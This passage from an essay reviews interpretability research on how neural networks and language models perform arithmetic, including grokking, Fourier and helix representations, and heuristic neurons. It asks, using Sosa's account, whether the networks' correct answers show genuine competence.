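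The dispute matters for the Clock as well, because Chughtai and colleagues modelled their evidence closely on that of Nanda and colleagues. Apparently, the right description of a network's procedure can still be in doubt when the weights are regular, a formula fits well and ablations succeed. But the dispute is about which general procedure the network uses. Neither side thinks that it consults a list of stored pairs, so a claim of competence could still hold.

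McCracken and colleagues think the solutions do have something in common. They start from the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which lets one identify a number from its remainders. If a number between 0 and 90 leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the number down to a set, and the sets have only one number in common. A prime modulus such as 113 can't be split into smaller factors, so a network has to use approximate sets. At frequency 14, for example, 13 is almost indistinguishable from 5 and 21, and frequency 35 then rules those two out.

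On this view, the Clock and the Pizza are two ways of carrying out the same plan. The theory also predicts that the number of frequencies a network needs grows only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues confirmed this in networks of several designs. For a modulus of 113, their theorem implies that four frequencies chosen at random will, at least half the time, put the right answer ahead of every other by more than a tenth of the maximum score. That agrees well with the three to five frequencies that Nanda and colleagues found. However, the plan doesn't specify how a network adds the angles, which is the question Zhong and colleagues asked. Whether two networks have the same competence therefore depends on how finely one describes the mechanism behind it.

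Work on modular multiplication suggests that a network's procedure can look messy because of how researchers order the numbers. Earlier researchers had found all frequencies in the embeddings of networks trained to multiply, which suggested a messier procedure than the Clock. Nguyen (2026), in *The Discrete-Log Clock*, argues that they had put the numbers in the wrong order. Every number from 1 to 112 is a power of 3, modulo 113, and multiplying powers of 3 means adding their exponents. For instance, 9 is 3² and 27 is 3³, so their product is 3⁵, which is 243, or 17 modulo 113. When Nguyen ordered the numbers by exponent, the many frequencies reduced to four key ones. In this order, 496 of the 512 neurons each responded mainly to a single frequency, compared with none in the old order.

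The pattern appeared in about 80% of training runs with different random starts. Nguyen reports no ablations, so the evidence that the answers depend on these frequencies is weaker than for addition. Still, the case shows how easily researchers can miss an algorithm by looking for it in the wrong terms, so finding only disorder inside a network does not show that it lacks a general procedure.

### The case for a competence

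The network that Nanda and colleagues studied does better on the four-item checklist than almost any other system could. The competence's range is all 12,769 input pairs, and the researchers could test every one instead of estimating from a sample. Its seat is the set of weights that place numbers on circles, add their angles and score the candidate answers. The conditions are that the weights are intact and the input consists of two of the 113 number tokens and an equals sign.

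It is harder to show that the network's correct answers manifest this competence, because a network that can add might still answer some questions from memory. Early in training, this network relied on memorized answers and did not use the key frequencies. But the ablations showed that the finished network fails without those frequencies and needs no others. So when it answers 13 to 55 + 71, there is good reason to think the answer comes from the same process as its other correct answers, as would be true of a machine that adds column by column.

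The network still relies on some stored information. It has no rule for working out where 55 belongs on each circle, and Chughtai and colleagues describe the embeddings in their own networks as memorized lookup tables. But this network stores only 113 entries, and a general procedure uses them to produce 12,769 answers, much as a general procedure uses the small table of single-digit sums in Levesque's pamphlet.

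*Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (Beckmann and Queloz, 2025) describes such cases more strongly, as "principled understanding", the highest of its three levels of understanding. A model reaches this level when it stops relying on memorized facts and finds a compact circuit that connects them. The modular network fits that definition very well, because it learned from examples to compute thousands of separate sums with a few rotations.

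A critic could reply that a pocket calculator also contains a compact circuit for addition, yet few people would say that it understands arithmetic. Beckmann and Queloz can answer that engineers built the calculator's circuit, whereas the network found its own. That difference is real, but it concerns how the circuit arose rather than what it can do now. Beckmann and Queloz also connect understanding with the ability to cope with new circumstances and to predict what would happen if things were different. The only new circumstances the modular network can cope with are new pairs of numbers. It seems safer to say that the network has a competence, which is all that credit requires, and to leave open whether it understands.

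### How narrow the competence is

The network can only add modulo 113, because its angles are all multiples of 1/113 of a turn. A person who understands clock arithmetic, by contrast, can switch from a 12-hour clock to a 24-hour one after a brief explanation. To study other moduli, Nanda and colleagues trained new networks. The network for 109 behaved the same way with the same settings, but the one for 53 generalized only after they increased the weight decay.

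The domain is also closed. *Grokking as a Subspace Search* (2026), which uses the rearrangement task, notes that its test set contains new combinations of elements but no new elements. The same holds for modular addition. A network can add 55 and 71 without having seen that pair because it has seen each number in many other pairs. If 71 had never appeared in training, the network would have had no examples from which to learn its place on the circles, so the procedure for adding angles would have had no learned angle for 71.

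The task is also unusually convenient for researchers because it has an exact mathematical structure and a single circuit solves it. Even so, the analysis took a great deal of manual work. Nanda and colleagues do not claim that larger models will be as tidy, and arithmetic in language models has turned out to be more complicated.

Some of this narrowness comes from the experiment's design. The input had no place for a modulus, so there was no way to specify a different one. The network's failure to transfer shows a limit of its own competence, but it is not evidence about what a network trained on many moduli would learn.

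## What does a sudden late rise in test accuracy show?

For about 10,000 epochs, or passes through its training data, the network that adds by rotation got the training pairs right and most of the others wrong. Then its test accuracy rose to almost 100%. Researchers call this kind of delayed rise grokking. Measurements inside the network show that it began to change from memorizing to a general ability thousands of epochs before the rise, although test accuracy alone makes the change look sudden.

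Power, Burda and colleagues at OpenAI first reported the effect in small transformers (*Grokking*, 2022). In their most dramatic example, they trained a network on half of the possible equations for division modulo 97. It got nearly all of these right within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half barely rose above chance until about 100,000 steps, and took nearly a million to match its training accuracy. Someone who stopped the run at 50,000 steps might have concluded that the network could only memorize.

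The length of the delay depended heavily on the amount of data. When the training data contained 25% to 30% of the equations for combining rearrangements of five objects, removing one percentage point made the typical wait for generalization 40% to 50% longer. With plenty of data, training and test accuracy rose more or less together. Some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, never led to generalization within the steps allowed, even when the training data contained 95% of the equations.

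### Memorization, circuit formation and cleanup

Nanda and colleagues knew which five key frequencies their finished network used, so they defined two measures of how much it relied on them at each point in training. The restricted loss is the network's loss when only the key frequencies remain in its logits, and it is low if rotation alone gives the right answers. The excluded loss is the network's loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed. Removing five frequencies would leave memorized answers, like a table of sums, mostly intact, so a low excluded loss suggests that the network is using memory, and a high one suggests that it is using rotation.

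| Phase | Epochs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss | Test loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0–1,400 | high | falls | high |
| Circuit formation | 1,400–9,400 | starts to fall | rises | still high |
| Cleanup | 9,400–14,000 | keeps falling | levels off | drops suddenly |

In the middle phase, the network shifts from using memory to using rotation, even on the pairs it has already memorized. The ordinary training and test losses barely move during this phase, so they alone wouldn't show the shift. The network might give 13 for a training pair at epoch 1,400 and again at epoch 14,000, but the first answer would come from memory and the second from rotation, so only the second could manifest a competence to add.

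A simplified example shows how gradual changes inside a network can produce a sudden rise in test accuracy. Suppose that for 55 + 71, a pair outside the training data, the rotation circuit adds 4 to the logit for 13, while leftover memorization happens to add 6 to the logit for 90. The network answers 90. As training continues, the circuit's contribution grows and the memorization's shrinks. Once the circuit's contribution is larger, the network answers 13. Accuracy depends only on which logit is highest, so it doesn't change until that point. On a training pair, both contributions favour the right answer, so training accuracy stays at 100% throughout.

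The jump therefore does not show when the network acquired the competence. In Sosa's terms, much of the seat was in place well before epoch 9,400, but the memorized material kept it from producing correct test answers, much as drink can keep a skilled driver from driving well. One could object that drink wears off, whereas the memorized material is in the weights and so belongs to the seat. On that view, the network acquired the competence later, but the jump would still mark the end of a gradual process.

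A practical drawback of both measures is that a researcher has to understand the finished network before calculating them. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, describes this as typical of such measures. Nanda and colleagues could explain the jump afterwards but had no general way to predict when one would come.

### Why the general solution wins

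A network can keep changing after it gets every training pair right. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (Varma, Shah and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to two opposing pressures. The loss keeps falling as the logits for the right answers grow, which favours larger weights, while weight decay favours smaller ones. Together, these pressures favour the circuit that produces large logits from small weights, which the paper calls the more efficient circuit. If the general circuit is more efficient but slower to learn, the network will memorize first and generalize later.

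A memorizing circuit becomes less efficient as the training set grows, because it must store every extra pair. A general circuit handles new pairs without storing anything more. Varma and colleagues checked this by training some networks on random labels, which a network can only memorize, and others on so much data that they relied almost entirely on rotation. As the data grew, the memorizing networks needed larger weights to reach a given logit, but the others did not.

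There should then be a critical amount of data below which memorizing is more efficient. If a network has already grokked and its training continues on a subset smaller than this, it should go back to memorizing. Varma and colleagues trained networks on every pair for addition modulo 113 and then continued with only some of the pairs. Below a certain number of pairs, accuracy on the rest fell from perfect to nearly zero. The threshold was sharp and, as the theory predicted, did not depend on the strength of the weight decay.

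The researchers also looked for partial grokking near the critical training-set size, where neither circuit has much of an advantage. Of 200 runs with between 1,500 and 2,050 training pairs, at least six ended with middling test accuracy, and the example they describe settled at 83%. This is much weaker support for the theory than the reversal, because the theory allowed for partial grokking without requiring it, and few runs showed it clearly.

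### Grokking without weight decay

The theory relies on weight decay, but Power and colleagues used none in their million-step run. Varma and colleagues accept that their explanation is incomplete. They suspect that ordinary training also favours the general circuit in some other way, and that weight decay strengthens this tendency.

Many networks, including those of Nanda and colleagues, fail to grok without weight decay or something similar. In *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025) trace this failure to rounding. Once a network gets every training pair right, it can lower the loss by scaling up all its logits, without changing any answer. Eventually the exponential of the right answer's logit is so much larger than the others that adding them no longer changes the computed sum. Standard 32-bit numbers have about seven significant digits, so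 adding 0.00000001 to 1 gives 1. The computed probability of the right answer is then exactly 1, its loss is exactly 0, and most of the training signal from that pair disappears.

Prieto and colleagues tested this in several ways. When they used 64-bit numbers, the collapse came later and test accuracy rose higher before stalling. When they replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows more slowly, networks grokked without weight decay while their weights grew substantially. When they removed the part of each training step that only scales up the logits, the delay disappeared.

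Smaller weights are therefore not essential to grokking. They may still govern the delay where weight decay is present. *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* (2026) derives the relation

delay ∝ (1/γ) × ln(M/G),

where M and G are the sums of the squared weights in the memorizing and generalizing states and γ is the rate at which training shrinks the weights. *The Weight Norm Sets the Grokking Timescale* (2026) describes experiments that held the size of the weights fixed. In modular arithmetic, keeping the weights too large lengthened the delay exponentially, but this effect did not carry over to every task.

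The rounding account and circuit efficiency are compatible, since they mostly explain different things. Rounding explains why training can stall before the general circuit takes over, but only circuit efficiency clearly predicts that a network will return to memorizing when the dataset shrinks.

### Does anything similar happen in language models?

Grokking normally occurs when a small network goes through the same few thousand examples thousands of times, whereas a large language model usually reads its training text about once. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, nevertheless claim to find grokking in OLMoE, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. They examined ten versions of the model saved during training and compared the loss on samples of training text with scores on tests of mathematics, coding, common sense and specialist knowledge.

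Li and colleagues report many local cases of grokking rather than a single moment when the whole model grokked. In each case, the loss on one group of training texts levelled off, and accuracy on a related group of test questions rose later. The delay tended to be longer for texts whose loss levelled off later.

OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. The experts a text passes through form its pathway. After the loss on a group of texts levelled off, the texts' pathways became more alike, and the choice of experts became more consistent from one layer to the next. Both measures correlated strongly with test scores.

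The correlation is interesting, but the term "grokking" fits the effect only loosely. Li and colleagues count a text as memorized when its loss is low and stable, which can happen before the model has trained on it. They acknowledge that earlier work might have called this generalization. They also grouped the test questions by the point in training after which the model always answered them correctly, so some rise in accuracy within each group was guaranteed. Similar pathways show that texts use some of the same parts of the model, but not what those parts compute.

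*A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models* (2026) finds a related delay in three much smaller models, with 35 to 130 million parameters. It divides test items on five points of grammar into familiar and unfamiliar groups, according to the models' exposure during training. Accuracy became high on the familiar items before it did on the unfamiliar ones. However, the relevant rule may have appeared elsewhere in the training text, so the unfamiliar items are not new in the way that an unseen sum is.

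Long training does not always bring generalization. In *Too Big to Think* (2025), Barron and White trained small language models on single-digit addition and subtraction but left out every question that combined 5 and 7. Their largest model, with 10.6 million parameters, scored about 98% overall, and the withheld questions accounted for the other 2%. After 1.5 million training steps, it still got all 40 attempts at them wrong.

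This was a single run with only four withheld questions, out of 200 in the whole task. Varma and colleagues had pointed out that in a very small domain, memorizing may remain the more efficient solution even with all the data, which could be what happened here. The smallest model, with about 1,500 parameters, answered the withheld questions correctly every time. But it scored 0% on additions involving numbers from 10 to 19, so its success on 5 + 7 was at most evidence of a competence with a very small range.

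### The jump as evidence of competence

A network can learn a general procedure without a sudden late rise in test accuracy. Nanda and colleagues found that the gap between training and test loss disappeared when they provided enough data. Prieto and colleagues removed the gap by changing the input, representing each number as a short random string of binary digits instead of its own symbol. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) produced grokking on images, language and molecules, and eliminated it on arithmetic.

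The clearest case comes from *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* by Yildirim (2026), an independent researcher. He fixed the magnitude of the vectors passing between a transformer's layers and limited the size of the logits. On addition modulo 113, ordinary networks took an average of about 54,000 epochs to generalize. The modified ones took about 2,500, and their training and test accuracy rose together. Keeping only the five strongest frequencies preserved more than 99% of test accuracy, so these networks also relied on a few rotations, although this check alone doesn't distinguish the Clock from the Pizza. On rearrangements of five objects, however, all the modified networks memorized the training data and none generalized.

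A sudden late rise in test accuracy also doesn't guarantee that a model has learned a general procedure. *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks* (Miller, O'Neill and Bui, 2023) reports grokking in linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data and has no circuits to discover. Varma and colleagues produced the same late rise with two lookup tables. The first had the right answers to the training and test questions, and the second had the right training answers but wrong test answers. They let training adjust only how much each table counted, and made the first table slower to learn but able to produce its answers with smaller weights. Test performance improved late, as in grokking, although every answer came from a table.

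Trained transformers can mislead in the same way. *Is Grokking Worthwhile?* (2026) describes a "fake grokked" transformer whose training curve looked right on questions that require combining two facts. It did not reach its answers through the intermediate fact, and it transferred what it had learned less well than networks that did. A late rise can also come from a better heuristic. For example, a Pizza network that had one circle and then gained two more would improve greatly but still fail on some pairs.

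How high test accuracy gets matters more than when it rises. A network that had only stored the training pairs could not answer 8,939 unseen pairs almost perfectly, whether it reached that accuracy early or late. The delay is evidence about how the mechanism behind the competence developed, because it shows that the network first fitted the same data without generalizing. It is also a reason to check for leftover memorization.

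### Does it matter how a network learned?

Sosa defines a competence by what an agent is disposed to do now and what grounds that disposition. If someone copied a grokked network's weights onto another computer, the copy would never have been through training, but it would place 55 and 71 on the same circles and get 13 by the same steps. It would be odd to credit the original with its answer but not the copy.

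The reversal that Varma and colleagues produced supports the same point. A network that has grokked and then gone back to memorizing no longer has the competence, so its past success is no reason to credit it for an answer it now retrieves from memory.

There is some reason to think a disposition's origins matter, since Sosa himself excludes drug-enhanced dispositions. In some of his networks, Yildirim wrote the cosines and sines for five frequencies into the embedding before training began, supplying part of the seat by hand. Those networks learned to add slightly sooner than his other modified networks. He arguably deserves some of the credit for the competence they have. But whether a particular answer manifests that competence is a separate question, which depends on the process that produced the answer.

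Learning history is still essential evidence, especially the list of what was in the training data. The claim that these networks generalize depends on knowing which pairs were not on that list. Outsiders have no such list for most large language models, so they often cannot tell whether a sum the model got right was in its training data.

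## Do language models add numbers by one algorithm or by many heuristics?

The small networks that add by rotation learned only to add. A language model learns arithmetic while learning to predict text of every kind, and it may never settle on a single procedure. Researchers who looked inside language models have reported both large collections of partial rules and numbers laid out on circles, much as in the small networks. These findings overlap more than they seem to, but they are not fully consistent.

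### How Llama3-8B subtracts 68 from 226

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) examined four openly available models: Meta's Llama3-8B and Llama3-70B, and the older Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. Each prompt contained two numbers, an operator and an equals sign, such as "226 - 68 =", and the model had to answer in a single token, with no intermediate steps. The figures below are for Llama3-8B, and the other three models gave similar results.

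The researchers first located the circuit with activation patching, replacing parts of the model's activity on 226 − 68 with activity from other problems, such as 21 + 17. Only a few attention heads mattered. These heads copied the two numbers and the operator to the position of the equals sign, where MLP layers in the second half of the model produced the answer.

To check that the circuit was complete, the researchers replaced everything outside it with its average activity over many problems. Circuit faithfulness is the share of the whole model's performance that survives this:

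F = (N(circuit) − N(nothing)) / (N(model) − N(nothing)),

where N is the logit of the correct answer divided by the highest logit of any answer. F averaged 0.96 over the four operations. That is high, but it is not the share of problems the circuit gets right, because a correct answer with 96% of the top logit still loses.

About 200 neurons (1.5%) in each of the later MLP layers were enough for high faithfulness, for a total of 3,200 neurons per operation. Nikankin and colleagues plotted the activity of these neurons against the two input numbers and found recognisable patterns. One neuron was most active on subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and it raised the logits of numbers in that range. Others responded when the result ended in a certain digit, when a number left a certain remainder, or when the two inputs were equal.

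An automatic test matched 91% of the top neurons to at least one rule of this kind. The test was fairly lenient. For example, a neuron matched a rule covering 1,000 problems if at least 600 of them were among the 1,000 problems that activated the neuron most. The researchers also chose the types of rule after looking at the plots, and they acknowledge that this builds human categories into the result.

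Suppose that three rules apply to 226 − 68: the result lies between 150 and 180, it ends in 8, and it leaves remainder 2 on division by 3. The first two leave 158, 168 and 178, and the third leaves only 158. Each rule can be applied without knowing the answer. The range requires only a rough idea of the size of each number, the last digit follows from the final digits 6 and 8, and the remainder follows from the remainders of 226 and 68 on division by 3, which are 1 and 2. These three rules are an illustration, and the model's actual mixture is much larger.

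Each neuron adds a little to the logits of certain numbers rather than ruling the others out. If each of the three rules adds 1 to the numbers that satisfy it, 158 gets 3 and no other number gets more than 2, so the model answers 158.

### Evidence that the rules produce the answers

Nikankin and colleagues tested the rules with two kinds of ablation. In the first, they switched off every neuron of one heuristic type and tested the model on problems that the rule covered. Accuracy fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and it fell less on problems that the rule did not cover. Most answers stayed correct because other rules still supported them, and because some neurons had not been responding to every problem their rule covered.

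In the second, they worked out which rules should apply to each problem and switched off neurons that followed those rules. This did far more damage than switching off the same number of neurons whose rules did not apply. So the researchers could predict from the problem alone which neurons its answer would depend on. That would be hard to explain if the rules were only a convenient description.

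These neurons developed differently from those in the grokking networks. Nikankin and colleagues examined saved versions of Pythia at intervals of 10,000 training steps, from step 23,000, the earliest with good arithmetic, to the end of training at step 143,000. The final set of heuristic neurons built up gradually. At each point, the neurons that would last to the end accounted for an average of 79% of the heuristic neurons' total contribution. Switching off 25 relevant neurons per layer reduced accuracy to almost zero at every stage, so there was no sign of a different mechanism that the heuristics later replaced. One could still have existed before step 23,000.

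### Numbers on a helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with how models represent numbers. They found that GPT-J's activity for the numbers from 0 to 99 fits what they call a generalized helix. A person climbing a spiral staircase has a height, which keeps rising, and a position around the centre, which repeats. Similarly, each number a has one coordinate that grows steadily with a, plus the pair

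cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)

for each of four periods, T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. Position on the period-10 circle gives the last digit, and position on the period-2 circle shows whether the number is odd or even.

They then tested whether the model uses the helix. They ran GPT-J on one sum and replaced its activity at the first number with the values that the fitted helix gives for a different number. If addition depends on the helix, this should raise the logit of the new sum. The logit rose by 7.21 at the most responsive layer, compared with 8.34 when they inserted the model's real activity for the new number and 3.09 when they used a polynomial with as many coordinates as the helix. A helix fitted to the numbers in scrambled order had no such effect, so the result was not merely due to the curve's flexibility.

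At the equals sign, the activity fits a helix for the sum, a + b. Kantamneni and Tegmark conclude that the model uses a form of the Clock. In GPT-J, attention heads bring the two numbers' helices to the equals sign, MLP layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and layers 19 to 27 turn it into logits. For 36 + 59, the positions on the period-10 circle are 0.6 and 0.9 of a turn. They add up to 1.5 turns, which ends at the half-turn position shared by every number ending in 5. On the period-100 circle, 0.36 and 0.59 of a turn add up to 0.95. Because 100 is a multiple of every period, 95 and 195 have the same position on every circle, but they differ in the steadily growing coordinate.

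GPT-J's mistakes also suggest that it uses circles to add. It got 80.5% of the 10,000 sums of numbers from 0 to 99 right. Of the wrong numbers it gave, 45.7% were 10 too low and 27.9% were 10 too high. Suppose we score candidates for 36 + 59 as the Clock does, with equal weight on all four circles. The right answer, 95, scores 4. 94 scores only 1.12, but 85 scores 3.81, because it differs from 95 on just one circle. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that sums with a carry were no more common among the answers that were 10 too low than elsewhere, so forgotten carries, which would also make an answer 10 too low, don't seem to explain those errors.

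Kantamneni and Tegmark showed that two helices go into the MLP layers and a helix for the sum comes out, but they could not isolate how the layers carry out this central step. The helix for the sum had less effect in Llama3.1-8B, and they think that model probably uses additional or modified methods.

### 36 + 59 in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of the company's smaller models at the time, answered 36 + 59. Their method breaks the model's activity into recognisable features and estimates how much each one contributes to later ones. They found two parallel paths. One estimated the sum at roughly 92. The other determined that the last digit was 5, because a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Together, the paths favoured 95, the number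 ending in 5 closest to 92.

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got the answer, it replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and then added the tens. The traced process had no such step. This is probably because the model learned to explain sums from text in which people explain them, but learned to do sums through whatever changes to its weights improved its predictions. Nothing in training forces the model's explanation to match the method it uses.

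A model's account of its method is therefore poor evidence about where its competence lies. (Whether such an account is truthful is unrelated to circuit faithfulness, despite the similar name.) But a false account does not count against the answer manifesting competence, just as an archer who describes her technique wrongly can still hit the target through skill.

### Where the accounts agree and where they conflict

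These studies largely describe the same kind of mechanism at different levels. If a neuron's activity depends on position on the period-10 circle and peaks at sums ending in 5, someone examining that neuron alone would record the rule "the result ends in 5". A neuron that follows the period-2 circle would look like a rule about odd and even results, and one that follows the period-100 circle would respond most to a broad band of numbers, much like a range rule. Kantamneni and Tegmark found neurons in GPT-J with all these periods. The two paths in Claude also fit both descriptions, since one works like a range rule and the other like a last-digit rule. Nikankin and colleagues accept that models use such circular features but regard them as only part of the mechanism.

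The two accounts disagree about how the parts are organised. Nikankin and colleagues describe an unordered combination of independent rules, each of which affects the answer separately. Kantamneni and Tegmark describe a single representation of the sum that some layers compute and later layers use. The ablation results fit both. Damaging one rule mainly reduces accuracy on the problems it covers, as we would expect if the rules were independent, but the same thing could happen if many specialised neurons used one shared representation.

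Some of the disagreement may come from studying the same models in different conditions. Nikankin and colleagues used numbers up to 300 and a bare prompt, and GPT-J got only 23% of its additions right. Kantamneni and Tegmark used numbers below 100 and added an instruction to output only a number, which improved accuracy considerably. The conflict is more serious for the Llama models. Kantamneni and Tegmark note that the neurons Nikankin and colleagues found in Llama3-8B behave differently from those they found in GPT-J, so the Clock may describe one model well and the other incompletely.

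*Post-Routing Arithmetic in Llama-3* (Yan, 2026) found considerable order in Llama-3-8B, at least once the answer is in place. For sums with three-digit results, there was a sharp boundary about halfway through the model's 32 layers. Copying the activity at the last token of one prompt into another prompt always carried over the first prompt's answer from layer 17 on, and never did before that layer. Switching off attention from layer 18 onwards left at least 99.9% of the correct answers unchanged.

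Yan also edited single digits of the answer. To change 423 to 453, one subtracts the activity pattern for a tens digit of 2 and adds the pattern for 5. Patterns learned from results in the 400s failed on results with a different hundreds digit. But the set of patterns for one hundreds digit was close to a rotated copy of the set for another, and edits worked again after Yan applied that rotation, while random rotations did not help. There would be no reason to expect such regularity in an arbitrary collection of stored answers. However, these edits act on an answer that is already present, so they show how the model represents a result, not how it calculates one.

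### Symbols, words and code

If the heuristics belong to a competence for arithmetic, the model should use them however the problem is phrased. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same problems as symbols, Python code and short word problems. They ranked the most important neurons for each format and looked for those on all three lists. The overlap was greatest among the top 50 to 100 neurons in each layer. For addition and subtraction, keeping only the shared neurons in the later MLP layers preserved nearly all performance once the lists were long enough, while removing them made performance decline rapidly.

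Naganna and colleagues then took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the activity of the shared neurons from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected more than 97% of the failed additions and subtractions and 80% to 85% of the multiplications. Copying the activity of the same number of random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from the state of a shared circuit, not from the model using a different circuit.

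That conclusion is plausible, but the transplant is weaker evidence for it than the 97% suggests. These neurons produce the answer, so their activity in a successful run already favours the right number. Copying that activity shows that the last stage works in both formats and that something went wrong earlier, but not that the model can get from the words to the right activity by itself. The neurons' roles also shifted somewhat between formats. Only 30.6% of the shared neurons matched exactly the same families of rules in all three, although partial agreement was much higher.

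Llama-3-8B solved 96.9% of 2,520 multiplication problems when they were written as code, 75.4% when the same problems were written in symbols, and 65.3% when they were written in words. If the notation counts as part of Sosa's situation, the low score on word problems is weak evidence that the model cannot multiply, given its score on code. But a model that multiplies reliably only when the problem is written in Python has a less impressive competence than one that also does so in other notations.

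### Carrying as a matter of degree

Column addition goes from right to left, which gives each carry before the next column is added. A language model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to allow for carries from columns it has not yet written. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studies how Qwen3-4B handles these carries when adding three ten-digit numbers. Qwen3-4B is a small Alibaba model that reads and writes numbers one digit at a time.

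They define the carry potential, which measures how much the columns to the right contribute to the current one. In 123 + 392 + 136 = 651, the tens column adds up to 14 and the units column to 11, so the carry potential for the hundreds column is 14/10 + 11/100 = 1.51. The whole-number part, 1, is the carry. Adding it to the hundreds column's sum of 5 gives the hundreds digit, 6.

Wen and colleagues propose that the model holds a slightly inaccurate estimate of this potential and rounds it down. If the errors in the estimate follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the chance of getting the carry wrong by one is

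Q(δ/σ) + Q((1 − δ)/σ),

where δ is the fractional part of the potential and Q(x) is the chance that a standard normal variable exceeds x. The model's errors fit this formula reasonably well with σ at about 0.05. A potential of 1.51 then almost never leads to an error, while one of 0.98 does so about a third of the time. A machine that carries column by column would find the two equally easy.

The carry was also the weak point when the researchers tried to correct the model's answers. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the column total and the carry from the model's activity. The model got 86.3% of digits right. Digits calculated from the probe's column total and the *true* carry were right 96.0% of the time, compared with 90.5% for digits calculated from the true column total and the probe's carry. The model had therefore usually added the column correctly even when it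 wrote the wrong digit.

Wen and colleagues also pushed the final layer's activity towards the next digit. A small push changed the output when the activity was already close to the boundary between two digits, and otherwise a larger push was needed. This supports the idea of a continuous scale, but the final layer's activity is already sorted by the digit the model will write, so the result is weaker evidence about how the carry arises.

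The account fits well with Claude's rough estimate of size, since in both cases an approximate quantity has to determine an exact digit. It fits less well with thousands of separate rules, but the models tokenize numbers differently. Llama3-8B treats 226 as one token and can respond to it as a whole, while Qwen3-4B has to combine separate digits.

### Addition written out step by step

Models can also write out their working, as today's leading models usually do on harder problems. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (Dalton, 2026) follows Olmo-3-7B through three stages of post-training, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The first stage trains the model to imitate good answers, the second trains it to favour preferred answers, and the third rewards answers that a program can verify.

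Probes read the carries from the model's activity about equally well after the first and third stages, but attempts to change a carry mostly failed. An attempt succeeded if it changed one digit as the new carry required and left all the others unchanged. On 64 test pairs, the best method succeeded 1.6% of the time after the first stage and 12.5% after the third. A probe can evidently find information that the model does not use in that form, or that researchers do not yet know how to change.

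Post-training seems to have improved the steps the model writes more than its ability to use them. Dalton asked each version of the model for a final answer, using steps that another version had written. Steps from the third-stage model led to higher accuracy than steps from the other two, whichever version read them.

Dalton also tested whether the third-stage model relied on its written carries. Hiding only the step that used a carry did no more harm than hiding a random step. Hiding both that step and the one before it, where the model had usually worked out the carry, changed the relevant digit more often than hiding a random pair of steps. This is some evidence that the written carry helps produce the answer, although hiding the pair also disturbed other digits. If so, "carry the 1" can be part of how the model adds when it writes those words before answering, even though they were a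 false account of the process when Claude gave them afterwards. These findings cover only responses that reached an answer, and many responses to six-digit sums after the third stage did not.

### Can a collection of heuristics be a competence?

Sosa's definition of a competence does not require its basis in the agent to be simple. Llama3.1-8B correctly answers 98% of sums of numbers below 100, and neurons inside it account for that success. If we judge a disposition by what it reliably does, the model's disposition to answer these sums correctly looks like a competence to add small numbers.

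Partial rules can also combine to determine an answer completely. A number's last digit and its remainder on division by 3 together determine its remainder on division by 30, and any 30 consecutive numbers include exactly one with that remainder. Suppose a network had neurons for every last digit, every remainder on division by 3 and every range of 30 numbers, and the right ones were always active. It would get every sum in its domain right, and its collection of heuristics would meet the definition of an algorithm. McCracken and colleagues found something close to this in networks that do modular addition. In the earlier example of 55 + 71, however, the two rules left both 126 and 136 as possible answers, and the choice between them was a guess. Credit for a correct answer depends on whether the active rules single it out or leave the final choice partly to luck.

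Othello-GPT, the network trained on lists of moves, shows that heuristics can work on games outside the training data. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (2024), Adam Karvonen, Can Rager and two co-authors report that it keeps track of the board with many narrow rules. Under a typical rule, if a player has just moved to a certain square and certain neighbouring squares are occupied, then particular discs now belong to that player. No single rule covers all of Othello, yet the network made legal moves almost every time when its makers tested it beyond its training games. Nikankin and colleagues suggest that heuristics may be enough for a board game but that no heuristic is likely to cover every possible result in arithmetic. That is true of arithmetic as a whole, but the sums in their study had results below 1,000. Like Othello, this is a closed domain that a large enough set of rules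 could cover.

The objection is that real collections of this kind are patchy. Nikankin and colleagues compared 50 problems that Llama3-8B got right with 50 that it got wrong. The wrong ones had more of the relevant heuristic neurons on average, but those neurons gave the correct answer slightly less total support. So whether the model gets 226 − 68 right may depend on small differences in strength that have nothing to do with subtraction. By contrast, when the carrying step in a column-adding machine breaks, anyone who understands the machine can predict which sums will be wrong.

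Beckmann and Queloz think that trust in a system depends on whether it relies on a few unifying principles. A model's success on sums near 150 is good evidence about how it will do on sums near 900 if one procedure produces all its answers, but it may be weak evidence if hundreds of rules produce them.

This is a good reason to be careful about the range of a competence, but it does not rule out competence within that range. The failures are also more regular than the objection suggests. GPT-J's wrong answers were mostly off by exactly 10, and Qwen3-4B's errors clustered where the carry potential was close to a whole number. Someone who knew this could predict which sums the models were more likely to get wrong, as with the broken adding machine.

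Many heuristics could together make up one competence, because unity seems to be a matter of degree. Removing one type of heuristic from Llama3-8B does more damage than changing one entry in a table of sums, but less than disabling the carrying step in a column adder. Most human competences also have many parts. We count a driver's eyesight, reflexes and knowledge of the road as one competence because they work together on the same drive. Heuristics that contribute to the same answer work together in this way, unlike the entries in a table.

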